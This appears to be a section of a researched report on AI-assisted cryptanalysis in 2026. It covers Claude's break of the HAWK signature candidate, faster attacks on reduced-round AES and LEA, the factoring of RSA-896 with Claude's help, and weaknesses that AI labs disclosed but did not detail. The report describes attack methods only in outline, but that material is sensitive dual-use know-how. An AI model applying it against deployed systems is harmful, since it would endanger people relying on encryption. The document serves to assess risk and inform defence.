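The one Anthropic researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The researcher mostly gave advice on matters such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use. Several copies of the model worked in parallel with access to published papers. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and eventually changed the first copy's assessment. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

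The company told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026. It published it on 28 July and coordinated a simultaneous announcement on NIST's public mailing list. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) identifies Léo Ducas as one of the designers. Three years earlier, Ducas had co-written the slides showing that SALSA was far behind classical attacks on LWE.

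The attack on HAWK is the strongest public evidence that language-model agents can do cryptanalysis. HAWK was a live candidate that specialists had been trying to break, the model supplied the missing mathematical step, and anyone can run the attack on the small version. A known theorem indicated where to look, but this does not diminish the result much, because the specialists had the same theorem.

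### Seven rounds of AES

On the same day, Anthropic published a faster attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128. Mythos Preview made the best existing meet-in-the-middle attack 200 to 800 times faster by removing one of the guesses the attacker has to make. The work it builds on requires 2^105 chosen plaintexts, so nobody could carry out the attack. The seven-round attack listed in CryptanalysisBench uses a different technique and needs 1/256 as much data.

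People contributed little mathematics here, but they had to keep the model working on the problem. Its first response was that nobody could improve on existing attacks against such a well-studied cipher. A researcher told it to look for new ideas, suggested attacking seven rounds, and sent three more messages over the next three days, mostly telling it not to settle for easier problems. The model then found the main idea and refined it over several more days. In all, it produced about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

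Finding the attack took a week, but two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct. Nobody can run the attack to test it, so they had to follow the argument step by step. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, says the HAWK and AES results differ greatly in quality.

A later result on the cipher LEA is easier to check. According to Anthropic, the best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 plaintext pairs. Mythos Preview developed one that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and recovers a randomly chosen key within hours on a desktop computer. Anthropic had not yet worked out exactly how much data the attack needs, or why some keys are harder to recover than others.

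LEA, like Speck, is built from additions, rotations and XORs. This attack reduced the data needed by a much larger factor than trained networks have on Speck, but the earlier attack on LEA was very far from practical, whereas researchers had studied small versions of Speck so heavily that little room for improvement was left.

### Factoring records

RSA numbers are public factoring challenges, each the product of two large primes. In February 2020 a team factored RSA-250, which has 250 digits. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the computation used the number field sieve, as implemented in the open-source program CADO-NFS, and took about 2,700 core-years.

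Two larger numbers were factored in September 2026, only one of them with Claude's help. Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September. Scientific American writes that Lu seemingly used no AI, although Devin, an AI agent made by Cognition, gave conflicting reports. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 896 bits, or 270 digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) credits Claude and gives both prime factors, so anyone can confirm the result with one multiplication.

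Claude's contribution to factoring RSA-896 was engineering, since the algorithm was already decades old. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or about 1,100 GPUs at once on average. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that these GPUs would otherwise have been idle.

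RSA-896 is about seven times as hard to factor as RSA-250, by the standard formula for the running time of the number field sieve, so the 2020 software would have needed around 18,000 core-years. Each GPU therefore did roughly the work of 600 of the processor cores used in 2020. Moving such software to GPUs is difficult, and a model that can help one person do it makes large attacks easier, but it does not change how the required computation grows with key length.

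That growth still protects the keys in common use. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, applies the same formula to a 2,048-bit key and finds that factoring it is about 35 billion times as hard as factoring RSA-896. If RSA-896 takes 30 GPU-years, the larger key would take about a trillion.

### Lattice results and undisclosed findings

In November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice problems, including structured variants of LWE. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company found these results using unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum algorithm, which a panel of outside cryptographers analysed in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

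Structured LWE builds its equations from blocks of n numbers each. If the number of blocks stays fixed, the new algorithm's running time is roughly

n^(c · log n)

where c is a constant. This grows much more slowly than an exponential, so making the blocks longer adds far less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

The formula can't be used to estimate how many operations an attack needs at a particular size. For n = 256, the block length in the standardised version of Kyber, it would give 2^64 with logarithms to base 2 and c equal to 1. But CIRG estimated that attacking the smallest standard version would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. Kyber also reaches its higher security levels by adding blocks, not by lengthening them. Ryan (2026) likewise concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's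 lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

The negative findings are more relevant to the kind of attack that SALSA attempts. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on those that use unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured schemes can resist quantum computers. CIRG also asked AI companies to disclose which systems resisted their models and how much effort they had spent on each, information that case reports usually lack.

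CIRG mentions a separate set of attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. These attacks build on a complexity theory result by OpenAI and take slightly less than exponential time. In the same month, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers reported that agents under human supervision had found two weaknesses in systems that use 1,024-bit RSA.

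The most consequential findings are also the least documented. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in anyone's code. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. Three days before the announcement, US agencies had confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

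These findings concern deployed algorithms, whereas HAWK was only a candidate. But the two companies are withholding their methods and have not named the algorithms or said how much computation an attack would need. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close the weaknesses come to a practical break, or how much of the work the models did themselves.

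## What the evidence means for AI as a cyber capability

Companies, governments and standards bodies have begun to publish judgements of how much AI cryptanalysis matters. Some depend on findings that outsiders cannot inspect, and are therefore weaker evidence than an attack anyone can run. The published judgements also cover practical questions that experiments do not answer, such as how long it takes to replace a broken algorithm.

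### Why a broken primitive is worse than a bug

Fluri and colleagues point out that a break in a primitive defeats every system built on it at once, and may also undo the security of past systems. A software bug, by contrast, affects the programs that contain it, and their developers can often fix it within days.

Traffic from past systems is at risk because an eavesdropper can store it while it is still encrypted. Most encrypted connections start with a public-key exchange in which the two sides agree on a secret key. If someone later breaks the method behind that exchange, anyone who recorded the connection can calculate the key and read the rest. NSA (2026) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

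If an organisation stops using an old algorithm in year T and its data must stay secret for another s years, the algorithm has to remain unbroken until year T + s. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. Their most important systems must switch to new key-exchange methods by 2030 and new signatures by 2031. For data that must stay secret for ten years, the old key exchange therefore has to remain unbroken until 2040 for the important systems and 2045 for the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, which would make the corresponding date for their data 2037.

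Recorded traffic matters less for signatures, because a forged signature is useless once nobody accepts the old algorithm. Hardware is the exception, because many devices use a built-in signature check to decide whether to accept new firmware, and NSA notes that this check may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The owner may then have to replace the device.

Like a broken algorithm, a bug in a popular library can affect millions of systems, and a faulty random number generator can expose recorded traffic by letting an attacker reconstruct the keys. But developers can fix these bugs by correcting the code, without replacing the algorithm.

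### What official tests measure

Published assessments of AI cyber skills mostly concern software. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its cyber thresholds by whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities or automate attacks on defended targets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, a scale that does not separate cryptanalysis from other cyber skills.

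The cryptography tasks in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the designer hides a piece of text and plants a weakness that leads to it. Fluri and colleagues contrast these with real schemes, where nobody planted the weaknesses and some went unnoticed for years. A high score on planted weaknesses shows that a model recognises known kinds of mistake, but it is poor evidence about whether the model could find a new attack.

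Anthropic and OpenAI say they also test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time to act, but their statement gives no tasks, scores or failures. Anthropic says in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that it will keep using CryptanalysisBench to track progress. Fluri and colleagues suggest stating the security games in a formal proof system to cover attacks that are too slow to run. An agent could then submit a proof that its attack works, and a computer could check it. This would have helped with the attack on seven-round AES, which researchers had to check by hand.

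Standards bodies ask whether a scheme survives attack by anyone who tries. NIST encouraged cryptographers to attack the candidate signature schemes and look for errors in their specifications and security proofs (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists HAWK among the schemes that advanced after 18 months of evaluation.

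NIST had doubts about HAWK about ten weeks before Anthropic published its attack. In *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a mailing-list thread from May, John Preuß Mattsson quotes NIST's view that a main challenge for HAWK and one other scheme would be a better understanding of "their relatively novel security assumptions". NIST had identified the risk, but its process relies heavily on volunteers, so a candidate can advance without anyone knowing how much effort people have put into breaking it.

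Some entries in official databases are weak evidence. The OECD entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) lists the HAWK and AES findings as a potential future risk, but its text is AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

### The warnings of December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the NSA announced measures to speed up migration, citing quantum computing (NSA, 2026). On 2 December it also cited the discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, said that such a warning was "quite rare" and that he was fairly surprised to see it (Paoletto, 2026).

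Two official texts from that day describe the threat differently but don't necessarily conflict. In a joint statement with two other US bodies, NSA said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In its own release, NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but that phrase covers the discoveries and quantum computing together, and a threat can be significant over ten years without being immediate.

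R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) also finds "a strange tension" in the NSA's advice, which urges immediate acceleration but begins its six steps with an inventory of the cryptography in use. An inventory is a sensible place to start, but many organisations do not know which of their devices depend on which algorithms, so even an urgent migration will probably take a long time. One deadline is close, as a requirement under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, takes effect on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

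The US texts do not identify the affected algorithms. Matishak and Martin report that NSA's guidance tells operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that secure websites, sign software or protect cryptocurrencies, but does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them. The guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet upgrade. By NIST's usual estimates, breaking a key of that length takes about 2^16, or 65,000, times as much work as breaking a 2,048-bit one. Suggesting a longer RSA key would be odd if RSA were about to fail at every practical size, but the officials who wrote the guidance may also have avoided any advice that would reveal the affected algorithm.

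Anthropic and OpenAI say in their statement that the post-quantum standards use different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. The weaknesses are therefore probably in the public-key methods that those standards replace, such as RSA or elliptic curves, though neither company has confirmed this.

The closest thing to outside confirmation comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery is new and valid. Whitehouse also saw no immediate threat. A second government agency has therefore accepted the finding, but neither agency has published what resources an attack would require.

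*Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) lists US, UK and Australian agencies and eight technology companies that support faster migration to post-quantum cryptography. The eight include Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies' endorsement is not fully independent of the findings behind it.

### How experts judge the threat

Trained attack networks have not met early expectations. Meta AI's *Using AI to find post-quantum cryptography’s vulnerabilities* (2022) presented SALSA as a sign that full-scale systems might become vulnerable "as the power of ML models grows", but it also said that SALSA did not break industrial-strength schemes and that lattice cryptography remained a viable approach.

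Later work on LWE has not supported that forecast, since larger networks made little difference and the attacks still work only on parameters far from those deployed. The evidence therefore favours the view that trained networks do not threaten deployed systems. Classical attacks are the greater danger even to schemes with very sparse secrets, which are the most exposed.

Expectations for language-model agents are much higher. Fluri and colleagues write that attacks by these agents may soon match the published state of the art, and in places exceed it. Anthropic says Claude already does cryptographic research at the level of top experts, and that a year earlier models could not break even the most basic ciphers. Security experts interviewed in Alspach (2026), *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing*, think AI could help find weaknesses in current encryption faster, well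 before powerful quantum computers arrive.

The attack on HAWK supports this view. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team attacked the scheme using a different model, GPT-5.6, and a different mathematical route, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the result.

There is less evidence that agents can defeat designs that specialists have studied for decades. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 eight times as long, it broke nine more schemes at full strength, but mostly by exploiting faulty code. Public-key schemes may be the more promising targets. Unlike ordinary block ciphers, they need a mathematical structure that lets the key holder undo an operation nobody else can undo. An attacker can sometimes exploit that structure, as Claude did with HAWK.

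Results vary for designs without public keys. Anthropic reports a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, and improvements of less than a factor of ten in attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. The gain on 13 rounds of LEA was much larger, so it isn't safe to assume that all such ciphers will resist.

Others expect attackers to keep targeting weak implementations. Quantum Academy's *Can AI Break Encryption?* (2026), from a training company, argues that AI has made it easier to find library bugs and factor short RSA keys, but has not broken AES or ML-KEM. The record so far fits this view. Mythos Preview found exploitable bugs in several major cryptographic libraries before it found flaws in any algorithm, and most of the full-strength breaks in CryptanalysisBench came from coding errors.

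The choice of target also depends on the attacker. A criminal who wants one company's data has little reason to pay for mathematical research if a server bug gives access to it. An intelligence agency with years of recorded traffic has much more to gain from breaking a primitive. AI agents could therefore become expert cryptanalysts while most real attacks still exploit bad code.

The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. What Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed two days later doesn't contradict them, because a weakness can make an attack faster while the attack is still far too slow to carry out.

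### Using the same methods for defence

Standards bodies could use AI agents to attack every candidate before choosing a standard. At the price of the HAWK search, one search for each of the nine signature candidates would have cost about $900,000. That figure excludes the cost of checking results, and one search per candidate may not be enough. But replacing a standard already used in billions of devices would cost far more. When a search finds nothing, the testers would need to report the model, the computing effort and the approaches tried so that others could judge how reassuring the result is.

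Formal verification addresses implementation bugs with a computer-checked proof that code follows its specification on every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. In CryptanalysisBench, such a proof should expose the bugs behind ten of the 14 full-strength breaks, but not the faulty designs or specifications behind the other four. For KINDI, checking the security proof itself by computer would have helped, because the check would have failed at the false statement.

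Conservative parameters provide a safety margin against better attacks. If a new attack halves the effective key length, a scheme designed for 256 bits of security still has 128, while one designed for 128 has only 64. However, larger keys make a scheme slower or bulkier, and they don't help if an attack breaks it completely. SIKE, for example, was broken by an attack that Anthropic says took an hour on a laptop.

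For LWE, the clearest precaution is to avoid very sparse secrets. According to Meta AI, industrial homomorphic encryption uses secrets with 1,024 to 2,048 entries or more, of which a few percent are non-zero. Two percent of 1,024 is about 20 entries, and researchers have recovered secrets of that length with that many non-zero entries, though with a larger modulus than the security guidelines allow. Dense secrets would remove this weakness but add noise and slow bootstrapping.

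Designers can also make algorithms easy to replace, a property called cryptographic agility. A protocol can include an identifier for the algorithm in use instead of being fixed to one, and programs can call cryptographic functions through a common interface. Hardware also needs spare capacity, because a common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while a signature from the smallest version of the post-quantum standard ML-DSA takes 2,420. NSA therefore tells buyers to make sure systems have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. Operators also have to disable the old algorithms, or an attacker may be able to trick both sides of a connection into using them.

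Otto calls agility, rather than faith in any single algorithm, the real measure of readiness. The post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA are a good reason for this. Both use structured lattices, and Anthropic said its November results "lower our long-term confidence" in such lattices, even though the attack is purely theoretical. Many websites already combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, so an eavesdropper has to break both.

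Official guidance is still incomplete. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* publication list includes a paper on cryptographic agility updated in June 2026, but the agency's report on the transition to the new standards has been a draft since November 2024.

### Who can test the models

Some developers now block requests for cryptanalysis, which kept GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 out of CryptanalysisBench. Fluri and colleagues could test Mythos 5 only because they worked with Anthropic researchers. Outsiders who want to measure the strongest models therefore depend on the companies that make them, and those companies can decide which results to allow.

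The safeguards make casual misuse harder, but their protection is uneven. A separate team used GPT-5.6 against HAWK, though the team may have had special access. Anyone can download the weights of GLM-5.2, which broke about two-thirds of the schemes with known practical attacks, so its developer cannot stop people from running it on their own computers. Vetted access for independent evaluators would allow more outside measurement without opening the strongest models to everyone.

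### How companies disclosed their findings

Anthropic published its first results in full after warning those most affected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company thanked HAWK's designers for helping to verify the attack. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a vendor's newsletter, a cryptographer independently confirmed the result about five hours after it appeared on NIST's mailing list, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the posting. The designers had known about the attack since June, so they had much longer than 17 hours to assess it.

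| Finding | Told before publication | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | designers, US government, industry partners | full attack and demonstration code |
| Seven-round AES | US government, industry partners | full attack and part of the model's reasoning |
| Structured lattices | outside cryptographers, US government | full papers |
| Cryptography in current use | US government | that weaknesses exist, but no algorithm, method or cost |

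Even temporary secrecy can let misinformation spread. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumours before the lattice papers appeared, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. Three of the four papers turned out to support the security of lattice cryptography.

In July, Anthropic asked how researchers should respond if a model found an attack with immediate real-world impact, and said that academia, government and industry should all help decide. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government decided privately how to disclose the December findings, which do not include such an attack. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies have restricted access to the research.

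Withholding the methods gives defenders time to migrate, though nobody knows how much. Most can start without knowing which algorithm is affected, because they already have to replace all their quantum-vulnerable public-key methods. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, but they do not say whether they found the same ones. They warn that "American labs are not the only research labs".
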